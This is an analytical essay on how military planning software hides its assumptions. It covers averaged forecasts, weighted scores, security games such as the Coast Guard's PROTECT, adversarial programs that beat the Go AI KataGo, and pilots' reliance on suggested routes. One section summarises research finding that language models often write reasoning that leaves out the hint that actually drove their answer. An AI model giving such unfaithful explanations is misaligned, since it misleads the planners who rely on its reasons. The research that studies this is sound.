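A planner who knew that the simulated artillery was slow could discount a plan that leaves trucks waiting at the bridge. But planners usually see only the recommendation. Nobody could read the thousands of results behind it, so the software has to cut them down to fit on a screen, and it often cuts the information a planner would need to see what the plan depends on.

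### From a thousand runs to one arrival time

Suppose the brigade's tool simulates the split convoy 1,000 times, with 27 trucks on the bridge road and 13 on the hill road. The engineers aren't sure how quickly the bridge can take loaded trucks. In 700 of the runs, a truck crosses every six minutes and the last one reaches the town at 03:36. In 200 runs, the interval is eight minutes and the last truck arrives at 04:28. In the remaining 100, the interval is twelve minutes and the last truck arrives at 06:12, missing the 06:00 deadline.

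The split plan's average arrival time is 04:02. If the screen shows only that figure, the plan seems to have almost two hours to spare, but the convoy is late on one night in ten and never arrives at 04:02. Sending all forty trucks through the hills avoids the bridge, so the last truck arrives at 04:57 in every run. A tool that ranks plans by average arrival time ranks this plan below the split.

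Displaying "a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time" would be better, but it would still not show that the figure comes from the engineers' guess about the bridge. A planner might reasonably assume it was based on records of past convoys.

Rejected plans disappear as well. Suppose an officer who wants a safety margin tells the tool to accept only plans that bring in the last truck by 04:30, which excludes the all-hills plan. If the bridge takes a truck every six minutes, every plan that meets the limit sends at least nine trucks over it. In trying to make the plan safer, the officer has removed the only one that could survive the loss of the bridge. The screen lists only the plans that passed, so a colleague would have to find the setting to learn why the all-hills plan is missing.

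### Two aims in one score

Most missions have more than one aim. The automated system that Park and colleagues propose ends by selecting the course of action that best achieves the mission while minimising risk. Those aims conflict whenever the safer plan is slower, and the software can't choose between plans without a measure of how much risk to accept for a given gain in mission success.

Take two plans with marks out of ten. Plan A scores 9 for speed and 5 for safety, while Plan B scores 5 for speed and 8 for safety. If *w* is the weight on speed and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, the totals are

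- Plan A: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*
- Plan B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

With equal weights on speed and safety, plan A beats plan B by 7.0 to 6.5. With a weight of 0.4 on speed, B wins by 6.8 to 6.6. The order changes when the weight on speed is 3/7, or about 0.43. A screen can display "A 7.0, B 6.5" without showing the weights, and it is even less likely to show this threshold. The threshold is more useful than the scores because it turns the ranking into something a commander can judge. Plan A scores four points higher on speed and three points lower on safety, so it is the better plan only if a point of speed is worth more than three-quarters of a point of safety.

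Showing the weights alone would be of limited help, because a weight can't be interpreted without the scale behind it. Suppose the speed score starts at ten and loses a point for each hour of delay, so A, which is one hour late, scores 9 and B, which is five hours late, scores 5. If the designer had taken off half a point per hour instead, the speed scores would be 9.5 and 7.5. B would then win by 7.75 to 7.25 with the same equal weights, and A would lead only if the weight on speed were above 3/5.

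Adding up weighted scores can also hide a good compromise. Plan C scores 7 for speed and 6.4 for safety, which makes it the only one of the three with at least 6 on both. It doesn't rank first under any choice of weights, because B scores higher at every weight up to 3/7 and A scores higher from there on. A commander who wanted a plan with no serious weakness would choose C, but a tool that shows only the top plan would never display it.

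### Three options and one bridge

Commanders ask for several options partly in case the first one fails. With the 04:30 limit in place, the brigade's tool might offer three options, sending 27, 24 or 30 trucks over the bridge and the rest through the hills. The last trucks would arrive at 03:36, 03:45 and 03:54 respectively. The options have different timetables and scores, and perhaps different names, but all of them need the bridge.

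If there is a 10 per cent chance that the bridge can't carry loaded trucks at all, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three options fail together. A planner who thought the failures were independent would put that chance at 0.1 per cent. The all-hills plan would have protected against this, but the tool has already discarded it.

Programs that try to produce variety usually measure how different the plans look. An officer choosing among FOX-GA's different formations was still relying on the same six enemy plans. Schubert and colleagues can group their results by where the platoons stand, but every group faces the same recorded enemy route. They leave open the question of how best to group results to give a decision-maker clear support.

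### How assumptions build up

The International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned Arthur Holland Michel's report on military decision support, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). It finds assumptions in the system, in its user and in the interaction between the two.

The system relies on assumptions to turn data into information. Software can count the calls between two phones exactly, but concluding that the owners belong to the same organisation requires assuming that frequent calls mean an organisational link and that nobody else uses the phones. Holland Michel argues that tools which do more tasks embed more such assumptions. A simple tool reports that a vehicle is driving faster than those around it, and an officer decides whether that makes it a threat. A more automated tool labels the vehicle a threat. The link between speed and danger is an assumption either way, but with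 the more automated tool the officer no longer has to make it and may not notice it.

Holland Michel goes further with machine learning, saying that each of a model's millions of parameters is in a sense an assumption. That stretches the word, because a staff can ask whether a bridge will hold but not whether a single parameter is valid. His practical point still holds, because nobody could list all the assumptions built into such a model.

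Users also supply assumptions, some of which later look like the tool's results. An officer setting up a planning tool may have to rank targets by importance, and hours later the tool's recommendation reflects that ranking. The ICRC report cites evidence that people may be less critical of a system they set up themselves.

Assumptions also drop out of sight in the interaction between person and system. Uncertainty about a vehicle's position and uncertainty about its speed have no common unit, and there is generally no accepted standard for displaying either. Displaying everything could overload the user. A map with no protected sites marked looks the same whether the area has none or nobody loaded the list of them. Before American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had failed to load such a list into the attacking aircraft's system,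 which contributed to the misidentification of the hospital.

Holland Michel worries most about systems that merge several analyses. One system might detect a target, estimate its role, simulate different attacks, choose between them, and give a person one recommendation to approve or reject. Small chances of error at each step compound. Someone who sees only the final recommendation, and not the result of each step, can't question the weakest step and has to decide whether to trust the whole system.

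Whether an assumption matters also depends on the mission. Leaving secondary explosions out of the estimate was disastrous at Hawija, but it would matter much less for a strike on one person in open country. An official told the investigation that it should have been unreasonable to rely on the estimate when the target was known to be a bomb factory. A standard warning in the software's manual is the same for every target, so someone has to check the tool's assumptions against each one.

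Holland Michel relied on interviews and published research, and he acknowledges that few studies had looked at machine-learning tools in military decisions. He argues well that more complex tools will leave less room for human judgment, but this is a forecast, and he has no measurements of how much room they leave. In its comments on the report, the ICRC urges particular caution about tools that recommend courses of action. In a later submission to the United Nations, it said that computer outputs must support human decisions and not replace them.

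### Written explanations from language models

Asking the tool why it recommended a plan may not reveal the plan's assumptions. Language models answer such questions fluently, and many write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common failures: stating reasons that are not the model's real ones, and leaving out something that was causally important, as happens when an assumption stays hidden.

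*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how written reasoning can fail to show what an answer depends on. In faithful reasoning, information in the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. But information can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. The written steps may then look sound even though changing them would not change the answer.

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint at a particular answer, pick out the cases where the hint changed the response, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises, the rate at which reasoning models disclosed relying on the hint was often below 20 per cent. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) adds that models often invented a derivation that led to the hinted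 answer. It also describes earlier tests in which reordering multiple-choice options changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation gave some other, logical-sounding reason.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

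A military brief contains many accidental hints. If it mentions that the commander used the bridge last month, a model might recommend the bridge for that reason but justify the choice by travel times. Every detail of that justification could be accurate, and it would still omit the actual reason for the recommendation.

Written reasoning may still be useful despite these results. Many of the tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model probably does need it to schedule forty trucks, so the arithmetic it shows may well be the arithmetic it used. Its account of why it preferred one road is less trustworthy, because it could have chosen the road before writing anything. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites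 findings that unfaithful reasoning is frequent even without planted hints. It also cites findings suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, but the planner may see only the output.

A planner can check a model's explanation by changing the factor given as decisive and running the model again. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, uses this approach to measure faithfulness. Suppose a model recommends sending 27 of 40 trucks over a bridge, and the stated reason is that one can cross every six minutes. If the planner changes six minutes to twelve, the best split becomes 16 and 24, so the recommendation should move substantially toward it. If it stays at 27 and 13, either something else decided it or the model can't do the arithmetic. Passing the test shows that the stated reason mattered, but the model may have left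 out others. And if the model filled a gap in the brief with a typical value, it may never have treated that value as a choice that needed explaining.

### Whether human staffs do any better

Human staffs also lose most of this information. An officer who briefs three options doesn't describe the thirty that the staff rejected, and the weights a colonel applies mentally are harder to inspect than weights stored in a file. Doctrine calls for only a short list of assumptions. Software at least has to store the six-minute figure somewhere, and anyone with access can change it and rerun the plan. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would present each alternative with its strengths, weaknesses and underlying assumptions.

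That is a sensible design, but a tool that lists assumptions may not list the right ones. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step at which a staff should write down its assumptions. Three of the paper's four authors work for Scale AI, the contractor for the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning system. Each model read ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. It was instructed to separate assumptions sharply from facts. Another language model then marked the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts.

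The sixteen main models met 42.3 per cent of the requirements about assumptions. For known facts, the experts had also listed specific mistakes to look for, and the marker found these mistakes 44.4 per cent of the time. A typical mistake on these lists was treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Across the whole test, about six in ten of the missed requirements were omissions.

An assumption can be listed in a brief and still be hidden from the reader. According to the documents for a scenario about Cuba, Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas were willing to receive refugees, while four other governments were wary of onward migration. In its brief, Claude Opus 5 correctly listed as an assumption that "willing regional partners" and the UN would provide reception once terms were agreed, and it cited the right paragraph elsewhere. But a commander reading the brief wouldn't learn that only two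 of the governments had offered to take anyone.

The 44.4 per cent is probably too high. Four human planners marked a small sample of the same items. In the 42 cases where a majority of them agreed, they found a listed mistake in about 7, while the marking model found one in about 19. Some of the gap may come from a confusing rule under which a "pass" meant that the mistake was present. The test also has no briefs written by people, so it offers no comparison with a human staff. Part of the problem is length, because a brief short enough for a commander to read leaves things out, whoever writes it. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the word limit, the average model's score rose by about 0.1 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

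A full log could keep what the brief omits by recording every input and its origin, the weights, the constraints and the plans that each constraint excluded. For a language model, it would also need the exact prompt and model version. Most of this is easy to store, but an optimiser that uses branch and bound discards plans in groups, without examining most of them individually, so it can record only why it discarded each group. No log can contain an assumption that nobody entered, such as that the fuel is clean.

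The people who need the log must also be able to read it. According to officials, the analyst's note about the Minab school was outside the main targeting database. Outsiders have even less access. For example, the American military redacted further details of the aircraft's system from the public version of its Kunduz investigation.

Even people who know about a gap may not act on it. According to the ICRC report, the operators who shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020 probably knew that their air-defence systems did not take in data from air traffic control.

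Those operators had very little time, whereas a planning staff may have hours. The ICRC report cites an experiment in which a tool for developing courses of action cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. If a plan rests on 300 numbers and an officer needs a minute to check each, the checking takes five hours. The staff could check every number and still finish well within the old 16 hours, if the commander lets it use the saved time that way. The brigade with the forty trucks received its order at 18:00 and can leave at midnight, so 20 minutes of planning and five hours of checking would leave it 40 minutes for everything else.

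## What happens to an optimised plan when the opponent reacts

Five hours of checking can establish whether the bridge will carry loaded trucks, because the brigade's decision does not change the bridge. Sending the convoy across on a particular night does not make a flood more likely either. But an opponent may react to the plan. An artillery commander who learns of it, for example, will aim at the bridge. An adaptive opponent observes or anticipates a plan and changes behaviour in response. Against such an opponent, the probability of an attack depends on the plan, but the planning tool needs that probability to choose the plan.

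### Two depots and one patrol

Suppose a brigade has two supply depots, worth 10 and 6 points, and one patrol that can guard one of them each night. An attack on the guarded depot fails, and an attack on the other destroys it. In the past, 20 per cent of attacks fell on the first depot and 80 per cent on the second. An optimiser that assumes these percentages are fixed calculates an expected loss of 4.8 points per attack if the patrol always guards the first depot (0.8 × 6) and 2.0 points if it always guards the second (0.2 × 10). It therefore recommends guarding the second depot every night. An opponent who notices the pattern attacks the first depot, and the brigade loses 10 points, five times the forecast.

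The patrol can limit the damage by choosing at random. If it guards the first depot with probability *p*, an attack there costs 10(1 − *p*) on average and an attack on the second costs 6*p*. Raising *p* makes one attack less costly and the other more costly, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal:

10(1 − *p*) = 6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.625

Either attack then causes an average loss of 3.75. An opponent who knows the 62.5 per cent figure still can't raise that average without knowing where the patrol is tonight.

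| Plan | Loss if the opponent keeps to its old pattern | Loss if the opponent reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the second depot | 2.0 | 10 |
| Always guard the first depot | 4.8 | 6 |
| Guard the first 62.5% of the time, at random | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Which plan is better depends on how likely the opponent is to react. If the chance is *r*, always guarding the second depot costs 2(1 − *r*) + 10*r*, or 2 + 8*r*. This is less than 3.75 only if *r* is below about 22 per cent. A compromise, such as guarding the first depot 30 per cent of the time, doesn't help. For any *p* up to 0.625 the expected loss is

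2 + 8*r* + *p*(2.8 − 12.8*r*)

This is a straight line in *p*, so the best choice is always at one end of the range, and it switches to the other end at the same 22 per cent.

The old attack record may also be less informative than it looks. If the patrol used to spend most nights at the first depot, the opponent had good reason to attack the second, and the 80 per cent partly reflects where the patrol was. An optimiser that moved the patrol to the second depot because of that record would remove the deterrent that kept attackers away from the first, which is more valuable.

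### Leader-follower games and attacker-defender models

Game theorists call this kind of problem a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The defender commits to a plan, the attacker learns it, and the attacker then picks a target. In a security game the plan is a set of probabilities. If *x*ᵢ is the chance that the defence stops an attack on target *i*, *R*ᵢ the defender's reward for stopping it and *P*ᵢ the (negative) payoff for failing, then an attack on *i* is worth

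*x*ᵢ*R*ᵢ + (1 − *x*ᵢ)*P*ᵢ

to the defender. The attacker has a similar formula with its own values. The program looks for the probabilities that give the defender the best result, on the assumption that the attacker will respond by choosing the target that suits it best. In a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, this amounts to making the worst possible loss as small as it can be, as in the depot example.

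Unlike a patrol, which can move each night, a wall is fixed and visible to the opponent. If the brigade could wall only one depot, it should choose the first and accept a loss of 6 when the opponent attacks the second. With the random patrol, the average loss is 3.75, so keeping the patrol's location secret reduces the loss by 2.25 points per attack.

Attacker-defender models deal with visible defences, and they usually let the defender make the best of what remains after an attack. The full version has three steps:

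min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *y* of *L*(*d*, *a*, *y*)

The defender chooses what to protect, the opponent sees that choice and decides what to attack, and the defender then responds in the way that keeps the loss as low as possible. Suppose a brigade's convoy of forty trucks can take either a road over a bridge or a road through the hills. The opponent can block one of them before midnight, and the brigade will find out in time to change the route. If the opponent blocks the bridge, all the trucks go through the hills and the last arrives at 04:57. If it blocks the hill road, they all cross the bridge and the last arrives at 04:54. The convoy meets its 06:00 deadline in both cases, so protecting the bridge doesn't help it arrive on time. If the deadline were 04:30, blocking either road would make the convoy late, and if the brigade protected only one, the opponent would block the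 other. Planners wouldn't find either result by scoring each road's risk separately.

### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a security game to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes the system, which researchers at the University of Southern California developed with the Coast Guard. Related software was already used to place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and to help schedule air marshals. According to Defense Media Network, the developers considered every port in the country and chose Boston partly for its relatively simple geography.

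PROTECT divides the port into nine patrol areas. Each patrol starts at the base area, visits other areas and returns within a time limit. At each stop, the crew carries out a shorter or longer activity. A longer one is more likely to catch an attacker but leaves time for fewer areas. The researchers had first tried to send boats from target to target, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and looked like micromanagement of the crews.

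A risk analysis company supplied the value of each target, based on factors such as economic damage and loss of life. For simplicity, the researchers assumed a zero-sum game. Earlier systems did not use this assumption, partly because a terrorist might welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

PROTECT's main departure from those systems is that it doesn't assume a perfectly rational attacker. It uses a quantal response model, in which the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of an attack on target *i* is

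*q*ᵢ = e^(*λU*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*λU*ⱼ)

where *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i* and *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. If one of two targets is worth a point more to the attacker, it picks that target 50 per cent of the time when *λ* is 0, 62 per cent when *λ* is 0.5, 82 per cent when it is 1.5 and 98 per cent when it is 4.

The support for the quantal response model comes from experiments with people. An and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rong Yang and colleagues in which it described subjects' behaviour in security games better than competing models did. The subjects evidently didn't always choose the target with the highest expected payoff. But they were not terrorists, and nobody has measured *λ* for a terrorist group. Coast Guard experts could suggest only a broad range. The researchers settled on 0.5 to 4 and built the schedule for a *λ* of 1.5,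 because that schedule did best on average across the range.

In simulations, this schedule gave the Coast Guard a better expected result over that range than a schedule built for a perfectly rational attacker. When An and colleagues simulated errors by randomly shifting each target's protection by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as might happen if another task called a crew away, PROTECT's schedule did better for every value of *λ* they tried. The other schedule minimises the worst loss, which tends to leave several targets tied for worst, and an error will probably leave one of them with less protection.

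The same thing happens with the depots. If the patrol means to guard the first depot on 62.5 per cent of nights but manages only 52.5 per cent, the defender loses 4.75 points to an attack there. If the patrol guards it on 72.5 per cent of nights, the defender loses 4.35 points to an attack on the second depot. A plan designed for the cleverest possible opponent can therefore be brittle when its own side carries it out imperfectly. The simulations are also limited because every simulated attacker followed the quantal response model that PROTECT assumes.

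The evidence from the port itself is encouraging but harder to interpret. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the more valuable areas didn't consistently get more visits. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits all week. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the same account. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews made the first documented reports of illicit activity in the port.

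However, the mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the evaluation can't separate the effect of the software from that of the advice. The evidence shows that the schedule became harder to predict, which was the software's purpose, but it doesn't measure whether the patrols would stop or deter a terrorist. New York followed in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then extended the system to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

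Random schedules can look wrong to the people who use them. One user asked why PROTECT had scheduled no patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. If one patrol a day starts at a randomly chosen hour, each hour has about an 8 per cent chance of never being chosen in 60 days, so on average about two of the 24 hours would have no patrol starts.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

American risk analysts have argued publicly about whether to assign probabilities to an opponent's choices. The Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review it. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the work for mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and for models far more detailed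 than the data could support. It also raised basic questions about how to model terrorist behaviour.

Probabilistic risk analysis often uses event trees, which break an attack into steps, such as choosing, producing and releasing a pathogen, and give each branch a probability. The reviewers argued that this is problematic for terrorism because terrorists adapt, and they suggested other tools. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", wording that let the department decide which ones qualified.

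Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) soon replied in defence of the method. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, they pointed out that businesses and governments had relied on probabilistic risk analysis for more than 30 years, in fields from industrial safety to medicine. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made the case at greater length in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability, whether of an attack, a flood or an equipment failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

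Brown and Cox (2011) rejected this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Unlike floods, terrorists look for information and compare attacks before they decide what to do. In a further reply, they argued that analysts' estimates of attack probabilities may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts don't.

In an invented case, a depot's alarm fails on one night in ten, and the opponent attacks on one night in twenty. An analyst who multiplies the two figures expects a successful attack on one night in 200. But if someone inside tells the opponent when the alarm is down, and the opponent attacks only then, every attack succeeds and the true figure is one night in twenty. Both of the analyst's inputs were correct, but the result was too low by a factor of ten.

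To rank defence plans, a tool needs the probability of each attack under each plan, which it can get only from some account of how the attacker chooses. Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can always state a probability, but an estimate made under one plan may not hold under another. An 80 per cent chance that the next attack would target the second depot was a reasonable estimate while the old patrols continued, but it may have been useless once the patrol moved.

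A probabilistic analyst can supply such an account. PROTECT's quantal response model gives every target a probability of attack and recalculates it when the patrols change. Other researchers have included the attacker's choice in decision trees for bioterrorism and shoulder-fired missiles. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how analysts had been using probabilities, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument.

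### Beating a superhuman Go program

Many learned policies are trained by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Any weakness that the program can exploit should then make it lose games and disappear with training, so these policies might be safer against an adaptive opponent. Go is a good test of this idea. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it. The best programs are far stronger than any human.

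In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

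The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead before moving. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

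A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so anyone relying on that estimate would get almost no warning. This cyclic attack beat the unpatched network in 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches before moving. That much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

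The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it has found a position that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

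Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and added two defences of their own. The first trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, the adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results of new or retrained adversaries against each defence.

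| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
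| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from capturing one back. That attack was new, but the others were variations on the ring, which a human can easily learn to handle. After nine rounds, the defended program beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it had apparently learned to resist particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, KataGo's developer said that there are combinatorially many kinds of cyclic fight and that an adversary has little reason to look further once it finds one that works.

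The defences did make attacks require more computing. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training didn't help it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, although nobody has assembled one.

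Newer networks may also do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and judges circular groups more accurately. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of the cyclic attack on these networks. Greater strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of resistance to the attack, since KataGo was already far better than any human when the attacks began.

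Results from other games are similar, with some exceptions. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test of programs that play competitive Pokémon, opponents trained to exploit the strongest programs reached a win rate of about 100 per cent. One of those programs had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, though strong humans could adapt and beat it after enough games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison in which an exploiting program eventually won more than half its games against policies from every training method. Training against a varied population of opponents mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker became steadily harder to exploit as it played more games against itself, so self-play can improve robustness as well as strength.

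An opponent may also remove actions that a policy depends on, for example by destroying a bridge. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on programs trained by self-play, mostly in simplified poker. An adversary that chose which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training didn't help the programs recover. These results suggest that testing a convoy policy with random road closures would underestimate the damage an opponent could do by choosing which roads to close.

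An army would keep its planning tool secret and change it from time to time, so an opponent could rarely practise against it as freely as the Go researchers played KataGo. This would not protect the tool completely, because an attack developed against one program can work on another. The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and human players have since used cyclic attacks against several others. An opponent could therefore practise on a commercial model that resembles the one inside the tool.

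### What guarding against the worst case costs

A plan designed for a clever opponent does worse against one that never changes its habits. If the opponent near the depots is of the second kind, the random patrol loses 3.75 points per attack where the fixed plan would have lost 2.0. This extra loss of 1.75 grows as planners allow for more threats. Suppose there is a third depot, worth 9, which the opponent can't reach. A planner who is unwilling to assume this must spread the patrol over all three, guarding the first depot 47 per cent of the time, the second 12 per cent and the third 41 per cent. The brigade's expected loss from an attack on either of the first two then rises from 3.75 to 5.3, which is 41 per cent higher than it needs to be, because the patrol spends so much time guarding a depot that can't be attacked.

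The staff might prefer to keep the fixed plan and switch when the opponent reacts, but one attack on the first depot would be little evidence of a reaction, because that depot already received a fifth of the attacks. Three in a row would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time under the old pattern, but by then the brigade would have lost 30 points, compared with an average of 11.25 with the random patrol. It would take about eleven attacks under the old pattern for the fixed plan's lower losses to make up the difference. The fixed plan makes more sense where each loss is small and attacks are frequent, because the staff can then learn about the opponent without losing much.

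Opponents also run short of time and scouts, follow habits, and misread what they see. Planners who assume a perfect opponent give up the chance to exploit these weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that made significant gains against flawed, hand-written opponents while staying competitive against near-perfect play. The result is promising, but the program played two small versions of poker in which researchers can calculate perfect play, and no one can calculate it for a brigade's opponent.

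A game model also replaces assumptions about how often attacks happen with assumptions about what the opponent wants. Suppose the staff believes that the opponent values the second depot at 12, because it holds the brigade's fuel, and the first at 3. If the patrol guards the first depot 21 per cent of the time, such an opponent still prefers to attack the second, and the brigade loses an average of 1.26 points per attack. But if the opponent values the depots as the brigade does, it will attack the first, and the average loss will be 7.9. The 21 per cent plan beats the 62.5 per cent plan only if the chance that the staff is wrong about the opponent's aims is below about 37 per cent. The 62.5 per cent plan loses an average of 3.75 points per attack whatever the opponent wants, which is a good reason to prefer it when the staff has little intelligence about those aims.

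That guarantee still depends on what the opponent can see. PROTECT assumes that attackers watch the patrols long enough to learn the probabilities but don't know which patrol will sail on the day. If the opponent can use a drone to check which depot is guarded before striking, it will always attack the other one. The brigade then loses an average of 7.5 points per attack with the random plan (0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10), but only 6 if it always guards the first depot. Before randomising its patrols, the brigade needs to find out whether the opponent can watch both depots at night.

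## How planners respond to a flawed recommendation

The usual safeguard against a bad recommendation is the person who has to approve it. An officer who knows that the river is in flood can refuse a plan that sends trucks over the bridge, however high its score. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, call this the typical "safety valve" for tools that fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. Whether it works depends on what people do after seeing the recommendation, so several researchers have tested this by deliberately giving people flawed advice.

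### Three versions of a flight-planning tool

The most detailed of these experiments comes from civil aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft that had run into bad weather after take-off. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training.

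Ten pilots used each version of the tool. In the first version, they sketched a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The second version added a route finder. Pilots could set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer looked for the shortest route within those limits. The third version displayed a suggested route as soon as a case opened, based on a default limit of no turbulence and no precipitation. Pilots with this version could still request other routes or sketch their own.

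The route finder assumed the weather forecast was correct. If the forecast put a storm just to one side of a route, the route finder counted the route as clear, although storms often stray from their predicted paths. The suggested route did not reveal this assumption.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In Case 1, thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all 30 pilots turned north. Of the 20 who had the route finder, 18 took the computer's route, which passed close to the forecast storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed further north. Layton and colleagues consider all these routes reasonable, but they found a statistically significant difference between the groups and could explain it.

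Pilots who sketched a route had to choose every leg, and at one point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue past the storm. To decide, they zoomed in on the map, where they could see how close the shorter leg came to the storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. The researchers had made a similar mistake. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast uncertainty, but they hadn't noticed that this would matter in Case 1.

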